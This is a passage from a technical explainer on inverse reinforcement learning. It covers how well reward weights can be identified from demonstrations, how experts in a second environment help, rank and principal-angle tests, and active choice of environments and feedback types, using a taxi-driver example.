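Several scores use only one of these two conditions. The determinant of Σδδᵀ, which omits p(1 − p), increases with feature variety but counts pairs with an obvious winner in full. Choosing the pair with the largest predicted gap in reward selects those pairs. Choosing the pair whose outcome is closest to 50–50 avoids them, but two identical options also split 50–50 and contribute nothing to H. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) similarly objects that this kind of uncertainty is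 local to each question and doesn't measure how much we know about the weights as a whole. The determinant of the full information matrix combines both conditions and did best in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

Because p depends on the weights we're trying to estimate, we can calculate the score from the current estimate or average it over several plausible sets of weights. *Optimal experimental design* describes averaging as a common approach for nonlinear models. The type of average can change which difference scores highest. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. A difference of 10 gives 19.7 units of information if the weight is 0.1 and 0.005 if it is 1, while a difference of 2.4 gives 1.4 and 0.44 respectively. The plain average is higher for 10, even though that choice would be almost useless if the weight were 1. The average of the logarithms is higher for 2.4.

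### The volume of the cone

When the expert always takes a best option, the possible weights form a cone, and there is no H to summarise. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* measures the ambiguity by the cone's volume inside the unit ball. By this measure, the best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left a smaller volume than pairwise comparisons, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume.

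As with the log-determinant, the volume can be small even when the weights are still very uncertain in one direction. In the menu of A, B and C, one choice left a wedge of 135 degrees for the first two weights and put no limit on the third, which leaves 37.5% of the ball. If further questions cut the wedge to 1 degree, the volume drops to 0.3%, but the third weight can still be positive or negative. In a problem with three features, a single tie makes the volume zero because it confines the weights to a plane, although many directions within that plane may remain. The largest angle between two weight vectors in the cone is therefore worth reporting too, since it is 180 degrees even for the 1-degree wedge.

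The volume also depends on the features' units. Suppose we know that two weights are positive and ask which is larger. Either answer leaves a 45-degree wedge of possible weights. If we measure the second feature in units ten times as large, its weight becomes ten times as large, and the same two answers leave wedges of about 84 and 6 degrees.

### Removing null directions first

If H has a null direction, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the log-determinant is minus infinity, and the trace of the inverse and the condition number are infinite. Every design with that null direction gets the same score, even if one is much better in other respects. Some directions, such as adding the same constant to the weights on a full set of category indicators, are null in every possible design, so we should remove them before computing any score.

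After settling the units, we restrict H to the directions that at least one available design can identify. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions. We can then score the smaller matrix VᵀHV as usual. Villin and colleagues do the equivalent when they take the smallest eigenvalue only over directions that at least one of their environments can identify.

Scores are comparable only if every design uses the same V. Suppose one design has eigenvalues (5, 5, 0) and another has (5, 5, 0.1) along the same three directions. If we removed null directions from each design separately, the smallest eigenvalue would be 5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the design that can't identify the third direction would look 50 times better. The pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and keeps the zeros as zeros, leads to the same mistake. Its trace is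 0.4 for the first design and 10.4 for the second.

Adding a prior makes the scores finite, but it can also hide a direction that we can't learn. Shen and colleagues describe a version of D-optimality that adds such a prior as a multiple of the identity matrix to H. If we add 1 to each eigenvalue, a design with eigenvalues (5, 5, 0) has a determinant of 36 and one with (3, 3, 1) has a determinant of 32. The first design scores higher even though we can never learn the third direction from it. We should check the rank of H before adding the prior.

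### Which score to use

The log-determinant is the best default for choosing what to observe next, because it ranks the options the same way whatever units the features are in, and it increases when we learn more about any direction in weight space. We should also check the smallest eigenvalue, with the features in sensible units, and rely on it more if we don't know where the reward weights will be used and a large error in any direction would do serious harm.

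We can use the trace of the inverse to report how accurate the weights are overall. If we need only one trade-off, the variance of c·θ is more relevant than any general score. If we know which choices the weights will have to predict, trace(H⁻¹L) is more relevant. The condition number is mainly useful for detecting near-dependence and numerical trouble. For an expert who always takes a best option, we can use the volume of the cone together with its largest angle. We can use mean pairwise distance to describe a menu, but we shouldn't use it to choose one.

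## What a second environment adds

Watching the taxi driver for another year would not tell us the weight on progress, because no number of trajectories reveals a direction of zero curvature, as Villin and colleagues point out. To learn that weight, we need choices made under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

A shaping term depends on the transition dynamics and the discount factor, so the same potential produces different rewards if either changes. Each environment therefore has its own shaping space, the span of the columns of its matrix B. If we observe experts in two environments, a change to the reward is undetectable only if it lies in both shaping spaces.

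A second environment cannot rule out a constant added to every reward, because a constant potential can produce the same shift in both environments. For example, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward at γ = 0.9, and a potential of −2 does the same at γ = 0.5. Changing only where the driver starts leaves B unchanged, so it helps only if the driver can then reach new states.

### A less patient driver

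Suppose a second driver works the same two stands with the same weights, (1, −1, 0), and the same temperature, β = 1, but has a discount factor of 0.5. We keep the feature values unchanged, so moving from L to R still counts as 0.9 of progress.

Progress is no longer a shaping term for this driver. Staying at L earns no progress, so the potential at L would have to be zero. Moving from R to L earns −1, so the potential at R would have to be 1. Moving from L to R would then earn 0.5, but it actually earns 0.9.

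The long-run feature totals show what we gain. As before, they assume random choices after the first action.

| Moving minus staying | In R | Moved | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From L, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| From R, γ = 0.9 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| From L, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| From R, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |

The less patient driver still gains 0.9 of progress by moving from L, but the loss of 1 in the next period now counts for only 0.5, which leaves 0.4. The four rows together have rank 3, so we can identify all three weights.

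We couldn't have recovered the weights from the second driver's choices alone, because those choices don't change if we add a multiple of (4, 0, −5) to the weights. The first driver's choices don't change if we add a multiple of (0, 0, 1). Since these directions differ, no change to the weights leaves both drivers' choices the same. We can infer from the first driver's choices that the weights on being in R and on moving are 1 and −1. We can infer from the second driver's choices that five times the weight on being in R plus four times the weight on progress is 5, so the weight on progress is 0.

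The difference in behaviour is large:

| Weights | Moves from L, γ = 0.9 | Moves from R, γ = 0.9 | Moves from L, γ = 0.5 | Moves from R, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 60.4% | 8.1% | 41.2% | 16.2% |
| (1, −1, 5) | 60.4% | 8.1% | 87.5% | 1.9% |

The feature values need to stay the same for both drivers. If we had recalculated progress with each driver's own discount factor, it would be a shaping term for both, and we could not recover its weight.

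We can change how likely a task is to continue, even though we usually can't choose how patient someone is. If a driver with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 knows that the shift has a 44% chance of ending after each period, the driver discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5, per period.

### From two policies to one reward

With one expert, we could write the reward as β ln π + BV, where V is the unknown list of state values. With two experts who share a reward and a temperature, both expressions must equal that reward, so

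B₁V₁ − B₂V₂ = β(ln π₂ − ln π₁)

We know the right-hand side from the two policies. The left-hand side has 2n unknown values for n states. If we can solve for V₁ up to a constant, we can recover the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if constants are the only rewards in both shaping spaces. They prove that the policies from two such environments either identify the reward up to a constant or cannot both be explained by the same reward. The environments can differ in discount factor, transition probabilities or both.

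Their definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it is equivalent to

rank [B₁, B₂] = 2n − 1

The matrix has 2n columns, and the shared constants always reduce its rank by one. The condition is necessary and sufficient when the reward can be anything. For the two taxi drivers, the rank is 3, as required.

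Environments without much structure pass the rank test easily. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 sets of random transition probabilities for 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35 (2 × 18 − 1) every time. A 100-cell grid also passed when the two experts differed only in how often a random step to a neighbouring cell replaced the intended move (20% of the time for one expert and 40% for the other).

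When only the discount factor differs, we can use a simpler test. We subtract every other action's transition matrix from that of one reference action and stack the results. The stack must have rank n − 1, which means only a constant potential has the same expected next value under every action. The taxi drivers pass because staying and moving lead to different stands. The size of the gap between the discount factors affects how much data we need, but not the result of this test.

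Rolland and colleagues also give an example with three states and two actions that fails the rank condition. The actions differ only in how they divide probability between the first two states, so the stack has rank 1 instead of 2. They use the example to show that a reward fitted to experts with two discount factors can give the wrong policy at a third. But the ranks they report imply that observing experts at three different discount factors would identify the reward up to a constant, although no two of them would. Adding a third environment can therefore be worthwhile even when every pair fails.

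### Putting the features into the test

When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, we can sometimes recover the weights even if the two shaping spaces share more than constants. The weights are ambiguous along a direction only if the corresponding combination of features lies in both spaces. Rolland and colleagues test for this with a larger matrix, whose blocks are shown in the table below. Each row of the table represents a set of matrix rows, one for each state-action pair.

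| What the rows check | Potential in environment 1 (n columns) | Potential in environment 2 (n columns) | Feature weights (d columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shaping term in environment 1 is also one in environment 2 | B₁ | B₂ | 0 |
| The same shaping term is a weighted sum of features | B₁ | 0 | Φ |

Each null vector of this matrix contains a potential for each environment and a change of weights, all of which describe the same change to the reward, apart from signs. If the features are linearly independent and no combination of them is constant, we can recover the weights if and only if the matrix has full column rank, 2n + d. If some combination of the features is constant, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and when it reaches this maximum we can recover the reward up to a constant.

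For the taxi drivers, the matrix has 8 rows and 7 columns. Its rank is 7, or 2 × 2 + 3. No combination of the features is constant, because all three are zero for staying at L, so we also recover the reward's additive constant.

Stacking the long-run feature differences, as in the first table, gives the same answer. It also lets us leave a state out of one environment, if an expert can't reach it there, while keeping it in the other.

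### Parts of the state that nobody can influence

Some directions in weight space stay hidden in every environment. For example, we can't learn how much a driver minds rain from one-off route choices or from choices at the taxi stands. The long-run total of this dislike depends on today's weather but not on the driver's action, so it is a shaping term. This is true for any discount factor and any climate, so recording drivers in more cities wouldn't help.

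Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one. They prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if the variable affects the rest of the state, as rain slows traffic, and behaves differently in each environment.

One example is a firm that decides how much to invest. Its state is its capital and productivity, each with 20 levels, and its investment doesn't affect productivity. The two environments differ in how much productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the rank would need to be 799, but it is 552, so the shaping spaces share 248 dimensions. Rewards that depend only on productivity account for only 20 of these, so the two environments must also be too alike in other ways.

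Rolland and colleagues solve this problem by writing the firm's reward as a weighted sum of three features: its sales, its capital after depreciation and its new investment. The larger matrix then has rank 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the two experts identify all three weights exactly. The 248 shared dimensions don't matter, because no combination of the three features lies among them. If we added a feature that depended only on productivity, we couldn't learn its weight.

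Even without such features, the recovered reward may still produce an optimal policy in a third environment. Any reward that fits both experts will do so if the intersection of the two observed shaping spaces lies within the third environment's shaping space. Rolland and colleagues express this condition as another comparison of ranks. The investment example satisfies it for a third environment with much larger fluctuations in productivity.

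Another experiment used a grid where the wind direction was part of the state and changed independently of the agent. Observing more experts, each with a different distribution of winds, revealed more of the reward until there were four experts, after which more experts added nothing. The data still did not determine a unique reward, but the recovered reward gave optimal policies under other wind distributions. This is weaker than recovering the reward up to a constant, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 to be necessary for exact transfer to every transition law in a neighbourhood.

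### When we have to estimate the transition probabilities

As in a single environment, sampling error can make the rank look higher than it is. If we record two drivers in identical environments and estimate the transition probabilities separately for each, the matrix [B₁, B₂] will probably pass the rank test even though the second driver adds no new direction.

Rolland and colleagues give a condition that guards against this. Let ε be a bound on the error in each action's transition matrix, measured by its spectral norm (the most that the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1). Let σ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated [B₁, B₂]. We use the second-smallest because constants always make the smallest one zero. The true environments pass the rank test if

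σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂)

where k is the number of actions. The proof rests on Weyl's inequality, which says that adding an error to a matrix can't change any singular value by more than the error's spectral norm. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a pair of environments that fails it may still be good enough.

For the taxi drivers, σ is 0.33, so ε must be below 0.18. With two stands, this holds if none of our transition probabilities is off by more than 9 percentage points. Rolland and colleagues also give a bound on ε that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observed transitions. By their bound, about 360 observations of each action, divided equally between the stands, would give us 95% confidence that ε is small enough.

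This only shows that the environments differ. Cao and colleagues note that errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities also cause errors in the estimated reward, and that the size of these errors depends mainly on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest.

### Angles between shaping spaces

A rank test gives the same result whether two environments differ slightly or a lot. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) replace it with principal angles, which measure how much the directions of two subspaces differ.

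The first principal angle between the two shaping spaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. We find each later angle the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already taken from the same space, until one space has none left. To compute the angles, we find perpendicular unit vectors that span each shaping space and make them the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles.

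The first angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the spaces also share something besides the constants, in which case the rank test fails. When the second angle is positive, its size measures how clearly the environments separate the remaining rewards.

We can picture each expert's data as confining the reward to a strip whose width reflects the sampling error. With two experts, the true reward could be anywhere in the overlap of their strips, which is a small square if the strips cross at a right angle and a long, thin diamond if they are nearly parallel. If the reward lies within a distance e of each strip's centre line, it can be up to e / sin(α/2) from the middle of the overlap, where α is the angle between the strips, here the second principal angle.

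For the taxi drivers, this angle is the difference between the arctangents of the two discount factors. The table compares three possible second drivers, each paired with the original driver, whose discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| Second driver's discount factor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of [B₁, B₂] | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second-smallest singular value | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.0075 |
| Largest safe error in a transition probability (percentage points) | 22 | 9 | 0.2 |
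| Second principal angle | 42° | 15° | 0.3° |
| Worst-case multiplier of the error, 1 / sin(α/2) | 2.8 | 7.5 | 360 |

All three pass the rank test, but a driver with a discount factor of 0.89 would be nearly useless to us.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this geometry to prove a guarantee for two experts with different transition probabilities. If each expert's behaviour is within ε of optimal under the recovered reward, a policy optimal for that reward loses at most a constant times ε / sin²(α/2) under any transition probabilities. With the softmax, the constant grows exponentially as the temperature falls and can be enormous, so the result is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss. The result also explains why the two environments in their earlier example pass the rank test but yield a reward with the wrong sign. The second angle in that example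 shrinks in proportion to the effect of the actions.

A test of the prediction used a grid with a steady wind, which blew north for one expert and east for the other. Stronger wind made the second angle larger and brought the recovered reward closer to the true one. It also improved the policies trained on that reward for a south wind and for a windless grid with relabelled actions.

If the largest principal angle between two environments is small, a reward learned in one transfers well to the other, although it may be badly wrong elsewhere. Villin and colleagues used principal angles to build sets of ten substantially different environments. With 100 trajectories from a single environment, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments averaged 0.18. Dividing the same number of trajectories equally among the ten reduced it to 0.03.

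With more than two environments, the angles for the best pair can understate how well all the environments together identify the reward. In the three-state example, the second angle is zero for every pair of discount factors, although three discount factors together identify the reward. Angles also ignore which features we use and how often the expert visits each state. Once we've chosen the features, a more informative measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the experts' information matrices, each weighted by the number of demonstrations from that expert.

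### If the reward isn't the same in both places

All these results assume that the experts share one reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert in a changing environment could replace two experts, if the expert adapts to the changes and the reward stays fixed. Using one person removes differences in taste, but the reward can still change if there is a change in something the features omit.

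Suppose a café opens at R before we record the second taxi driver, so this driver's weight on being in R is 2 instead of 1. The first driver's choices still give us weights of 1 on being in R and −1 on moving. But five times the weight on being in R plus four times the weight on progress is now 10 for the second driver. If we assume both drivers share the same weights, we'll conclude the weight on progress is 1.25. The weights (1, −1, 1.25) reproduce both drivers' behaviour, but neither driver cares about progress.

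More demonstrations from the two drivers wouldn't reveal the mistake. Each driver's choices determine two combinations of the weights, giving four equations for three unknowns. The one spare equation only tests whether the two drivers' weights on moving match. If the second driver had disliked moving twice as much, the equations would have had no solution, which Cao and colleagues describe as having no common reward. A second driver with the same weights but twice the temperature would also have failed this test, because all of that driver's weights would look half as large.

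More actions or environments give more spare equations, and so more ways to detect a false assumption. With real data, the equations never agree exactly, so we have to check whether they disagree by more than sampling error can explain. Small differences between the experts are less serious. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their guarantees still hold if the experts are not quite optimal for the common reward, with an extra error term that depends on how far the experts are from optimal. But when the second principal angle is small, even a slight difference between the experts' rewards can cause a large error in the recovered reward.

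## Choosing environments and questions

When we can choose where to record the expert or what to ask, we want the choice that will reduce the error most, so we have to predict how informative a demonstration will be before we see it.

### Two early methods

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how quickly a learner can find the reward if it can set any task. Every task uses the same environment, where the expert can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The learner adds a known reward to the expert's own in each state, and the expert always chooses optimally. If the learner adds −0.5 and the expert stays, the expert's own reward for that state must be at least 0.5. If rewards can't exceed 1, the learner next adds −0.75, which halves the remaining range.

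A demonstration here shows the expert's choice in every state, so the searches run in parallel. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each one to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the learner knows the size of the rewards it adds, it also recovers the scale, which we otherwise can't learn from this kind of expert.

The paper also considers tasks that the learner can't choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the expert gives a demonstration only if that policy loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, so the number of mistakes is at most a constant times d² ln(d/ε). The learner may still not find the true weights, because if the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

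In practice, we're more likely to have a set of environments to choose from. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one where they expect the current reward estimate to do worst. They sample many rewards from the posterior (the probabilities of different rewards given the demonstrations so far). For each environment, they find the policy with the smallest average loss over these samples, which is the best policy for the mean of the sampled rewards. They record the expert in the environment where this average loss is largest.

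An environment can be informative even if a robot loses nothing there by not knowing the reward. Suppose a reward of 1 is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. If both rooms are open, a robot that has to guess loses 0.5 on average. If the second room is locked, the robot loses nothing by going to the first, since it has no better option. The rule therefore records the expert with both rooms open. But a demonstration with the second room locked would also reveal where the reward is, because the expert would head for the first room only if the reward was there.

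One of the paper's examples is a maze with three goals and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out where the others are. After one demonstration in each of three chosen mazes, the learner had located all the goals and most of the lava.

### Going where the most is left to learn

Villin and colleagues also start with a fixed set of environments in which the expert has the same reward. In each round, the learner picks an environment and records one or more trajectories there. The method aims to minimize the largest loss in any environment in the set. It has five steps.

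1. Before recording anything, compute the information matrix of each environment under the random policy. This shows which directions the environment can identify. When fitting, ignore differences in feature totals along the other directions, so that sampling noise can't push the weights along them.
2. Visit the environments in turn for a warm-up period, then fit the weights to all the demonstrations.
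3. Compute the information matrix H_e of every environment e at the fitted weights. Add up the matrices for all the visits so far, and call the sum G.
4. Record the expert in the environment with the most information left to gain.
5. Refit the weights and return to step 3.

The information gain of an environment is

g(e) = the largest value of vᵀH_e v / vᵀGv

over all directions v that at least one environment can identify. The numerator is the information that another visit would add along v, and the denominator is the information we already have.

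Suppose that we have 100 units of information about the driver's time weight and 4 about the toll weight. Another morning in the town centre would add 20 units about time, and another morning at the toll bridges would add 2 about tolls. The town centre would add more information, but its relative gain is only 20/100 = 0.2, while that of the bridges is 2/4 = 0.5, so we go to the bridges. After three mornings there, we have 10 units about tolls, and both gains are 0.2. Since each gain is a ratio, changing the units of the features doesn't affect it.

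In their experiments, Villin and colleagues replace the largest ratio with the increase in the log-determinant of G, which accounts for the gains in all directions. We recommended the same score for choosing what to observe next. It takes little computation here because fitting the weights already produces the policies needed for the information matrices. The rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues requires computing more new policies in each round as the data accumulate.

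### How the error shrinks

Let v now be the error in the fitted weights. After a long enough warm-up, Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

vᵀGv ≤ ρ²

where ρ² is about 40d\*/m times a logarithm. Here m is the number of trajectories per round, and d\* is an upper bound on the effective dimension. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a confidence ellipsoid. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, it extends ρ/√λ either side of the estimate, so it is narrow where we have a lot of information and wide where we have little. The result allows for the fact that earlier demonstrations influenced where we recorded later ones.

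We can turn this into a bound on the loss in environment e:

1. Close to the true weights, the loss is at most vᵀH_e v.
2. By the definition of the gain, vᵀH_e v is at most g(e) times vᵀGv.
3. The loss is therefore at most g(e)ρ².

So the environment with the largest gain is also the one with the weakest guarantee, and going there improves it.

Over n rounds, the average gain falls roughly as 1/n, because each visit to an environment with gain g raises the log-determinant of G by at least ln(1 + g), but the log-determinant can rise in total by only about the number of identifiable directions times ln n. Ignoring logarithms, this gives a bound on the worst loss proportional to d\* times the number of identifiable directions, divided by the total number of trajectories.

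The number of environments doesn't appear in this bound, although it affects the length of the warm-up. If we visit the environments in turn (round-robin selection), the corresponding guarantee has the number of environments in place of the number of identifiable directions. With 1,000 environments and 20 directions, the round-robin guarantee is worse, since most visits may repeat what we already know.

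The theorem needs the warm-up because the information matrices depend on the weights, so a poor first estimate could lead us to choose the wrong environments. But the required warm-up is impractically long. With the 100-step trajectories and temperature of 0.05 in Villin and colleagues' experiments, it would take more than ten million rounds, even under the most favourable assumptions, and the experiments had only 100. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use the rule but doesn't guarantee its results in those experiments.

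### What more demonstrations can't fix

The guarantee changes if we use the weights in an environment outside the original set. Villin and colleagues split the error in the weights into a part along directions that at least one of the recorded environments can identify and a part along directions that none of them can. The first part contributes a loss that shrinks with the number of demonstrations, as before. The second contributes a bias of up to a constant times

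g⊥B²

where B is the largest length we allow for the weight vector, and g⊥ is the most information that the new environment provides along any uncovered direction of unit length.

The bridge and the tunnel don't cover the direction (1, 2), so we may infer the weights (0.05, 0) instead of (−0.2, −0.5). When the bypass opens, the driver takes it 73% of the time at β = 1, while a policy based on our weights takes it 38% of the time. Following that policy would lower the driver's reward by 0.27 a morning (including the entropy bonus), and observing a million more mornings at the bridge and the tunnel wouldn't reduce this loss. Here g⊥ is 1.4. It would be zero if the bypass offered the same trade-off between time and money as the bridge and the tunnel.

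Choosing well among the recorded environments reduces only the first part. To reduce the bias, we have to add an environment that covers the missing direction. We can use the rank tests to check whether a candidate covers it before we record anyone there.

A third source of loss is an expert who isn't quite optimal for the reward we want to learn. Villin and colleagues show that this adds a term proportional to the expert's own loss, and more data can't remove that term either. The same applies if we assume the wrong temperature. The bound on the expert's loss then grows with the square of the relative error in the temperature, so small errors do little harm.

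### Tests on random environments

Villin and colleagues also compared ways of choosing where to record the expert, using the test described earlier, with 10 environments, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 new environments. The environments had 20 states and 5 actions, with a separate feature for each state and action. Each method received one demonstration per round from a simulated noisy expert. The table shows the worst loss over the new environments, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

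| Method | Evenly diverse sets | Unevenly diverse sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up for a third of the rounds, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly diverse sets, each environment differed from the rest by about the same amount, so choosing among them helped little. The active rule visited all of them about equally often, and its loss was only 9% lower than that of round-robin selection. In the unevenly diverse sets, its loss was 36% lower than round-robin's, and it concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to most of the others.

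All the methods did much worse with the unevenly diverse sets, even though those environments had larger principal angles between them. The evolutionary search used to build these sets may be the reason. It changed environments mainly by redirecting actions to the starting state, which can make other states unreachable. If the expert can't reach a state in any of a set's environments, we can't learn that state's reward, however much the environments differ in other ways.

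The researchers also tried sets of equivalent environments, where a reward learned in one transfers perfectly to the rest. All the methods performed about equally well. If every environment has the same information matrix, G depends only on how many demonstrations there are, not on where we recorded them. But this was an easy case because the search began with ten copies of one environment, which already met its target, so it may have returned those copies.

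The warm-up didn't help. In the unevenly diverse sets, the worst loss over the original ten environments rose steadily with the share of rounds used for the warm-up. Using a third of the rounds raised the loss by about 15%, and using all of them, which is the same as round-robin selection, roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may naturally begin with environments that reveal directions not yet covered. Without a warm-up, G starts at zero, so they add a small constant to it along the identifiable directions.

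The choice of score also affected the loss on new environments, which was 12.63 with the log-determinant, 12.40 with the trace of G⁻¹H_e, and 15.23 with the largest ratio. The largest ratio measures only one direction at a time, so it doesn't account for whatever else a visit might reveal.

If we can't go back to the expert between rounds, we can choose all the environments in advance by computing the information matrices under the random policy. In these tests, that worked almost as well, with a loss of 12.64 using the trace, but in the mazes described next it did worse than round-robin selection. This may be because an expert who heads straight for a goal visits very different states from someone who wanders at random, so the random policy poorly predicted where the expert would be informative.

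### Why a maze with no way out can be informative

The second experiment used 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. All had the same three goals, where the expert earned a reward for waiting, but they had different walls, which blocked every goal in about a third of the mazes. Active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst loss that round-robin selection reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection also did best when there were only 5 or 20 mazes to choose from.

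The active rule often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In a maze with a reachable goal, the expert goes there and waits, so we see few choices anywhere else. If the goals are blocked but the rest of the maze is open, a noisy expert wanders and takes every action equally often, so we learn that the cells it can reach all have the same reward. At β = 0.05, an action worth 0.1 more than another would be about seven times as likely, so equal frequencies rule out even small differences.

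Kleine Buening and colleagues see it as an advantage that their rule generally picks environments the expert can solve, since the expected loss in an unsolvable one is close to zero. This may be the better policy with people. The simulated expert moves at random when there is nothing to gain, but a person in a sealed maze might search for a way out or just stop. We would then mistake their reaction to the maze for a preference among its cells. An unsolvable maze is useful only if we trust the softmax model in a situation that people rarely face.

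### Four kinds of feedback

We can also choose what kind of question to ask. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares four kinds of feedback from a person who makes no mistakes. Each answer gives one or more inequalities of the form θ·δ ≥ 0.

| Feedback | What the person prefers | Inequalities per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The action taken over every other action, at each step | Many |
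| Comparison | One of any two trajectories | One |
| Correction | An improved trajectory over the robot's own, from the same start | One |
| Stop | Staying where the robot is over letting it continue | One |

A ten-step demonstration with four actions per state gives up to 30 inequalities, which is why demonstrations did best in the five-answer test described earlier. A further test in the same small gridworld used budgets from 1 to 20 answers, with 100 random samples for each. Demonstrations left the smallest cone at every budget, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more answers. With corrections and stops, the cone's size levelled off while it was still wide.

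These budgets are measured in answers rather than in the person's time. If someone can answer ten comparison questions in the time it takes to give one demonstration, we should weigh one demonstration against ten comparisons.

The information gained from stops levels off because each stop concerns a single trajectory. A stop's feature difference contains only features of the states and actions along that trajectory, so repeatedly stopping the robot on similar routes tests the same few directions. Corrections are limited in the same way, but less severely, because both trajectories must start in the same state.

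With unlimited answers, as mentioned earlier, comparisons do best. Corrections come second, then demonstrations and stops.

### Are comparisons always better?

Unlimited comparisons never leave a larger cone than the other three kinds of feedback do, because a comparison can use any two trajectories, including the pairs that the other kinds use. The paper states that the cone is strictly smaller, but that isn't always true.

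Suppose an environment has one starting state and only two trajectories, with a feature difference of δ. We learn that θ·δ ≥ 0 whether the expert demonstrates the better one or we ask which is better. Having more trajectories doesn't always help. If three routes differ only in having one, two or three scenic kilometres, we learn from the demonstration that the driver likes scenery, and we learn the same from any comparison.

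The proof relies on an assumption, stated in the appendix, that at least one comparison has an answer we couldn't deduce from the other feedback. The commute example satisfies this assumption. When a driver takes the coast road, we learn that it is better than the town road and the motorway, but not which of those two is better, and we could learn that from a comparison. So unlimited comparisons are never worse, and they are strictly better when this assumption holds.

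This result applies to a person who makes no mistakes. Demonstrations from a noisy expert also reveal how much better one action is than another, so comparing the second-best and third-best routes may add nothing. Comparisons can still help by pairing options that the expert never gets to choose between. We can't learn how much a driver dislikes rain from their route choices, but we can ask whether they would prefer a wet trip on the coast road or a dry one on the town road.

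In the same way, we could ask the taxi driver to compare a shift that starts at L with one that starts at R. Potential shaping changes a shift's total reward by an amount that depends on where the shift starts, so the answers would contain information about the weight on progress that no demonstration at γ = 0.9 in the endless task provides. This works only if the driver judges each shift by its total reward and can imagine both.

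### What one environment leaves open

If we can ask only about trajectories possible in one environment, some weights may remain ambiguous whatever kind of feedback we use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves this using the span of the feature differences between all trajectories possible in an environment. If a second environment has a feature difference outside the first one's span, some incorrect weights are consistent with every possible answer in the first environment but fail in the second.

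To find weights that fit the first environment but not the second, we take a feature difference from the second environment and subtract the part that lies in the first environment's span. The remainder is a null direction of the first environment, so adding any multiple of it to the true weights leaves the preferences there unchanged. A large enough multiple, with the right sign, reverses a preference in the second environment.

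A first environment with only the bridge and the tunnel determines the weights up to a multiple of (1, 2), the null direction we found earlier. A second environment with the bypass limits that multiple. Under the true weights, the driver gains 1.0 by taking the bypass instead of the free road. Each unit of (1, 2) added to those weights lowers the gain by 6, so adding more than a sixth of a unit makes the bypass look worse than the free road.

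Two environments with the same span can reveal different amounts about an expert who always takes a best option. With the menu of A, B and C, the follow-up question stayed within the original span but narrowed the wedge from 135 degrees to about 27. We therefore need to consider both an environment's rank and the inequalities it can provide.

### Covering every inequality

The paper's method for choosing environments and questions, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, works directly with these inequalities. It first lists every distinct inequality that any available answer could provide in any of the training environments. It then makes two greedy passes:

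1. Choose the environment that can provide the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments can provide them all.
2. Within those environments, choose the answer that provides the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the answers cover the whole list.

This order prioritizes using few environments over asking few questions, which makes sense if setting up environments takes most of the effort. But covering the whole list can take more questions than necessary, because some inequalities follow from others. With two features, the cone is a wedge with at most two edges, so two well-chosen inequalities can define the same cone as hundreds.

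The researchers tested the method on 6 × 6 gridworlds and on grids with lava. In each of 10 runs, they generated 50 environments of each type and held out 20% of them for testing. The lava environments had four features: distance to the goal (true weight −1), being on lava (−8), being next to lava (−2) and a penalty per step (−0.05). A baseline method chose the same number of answers at random across the training environments. For both methods, the researchers then fitted the weights with the maximum-margin approach of Abbeel and Ng.

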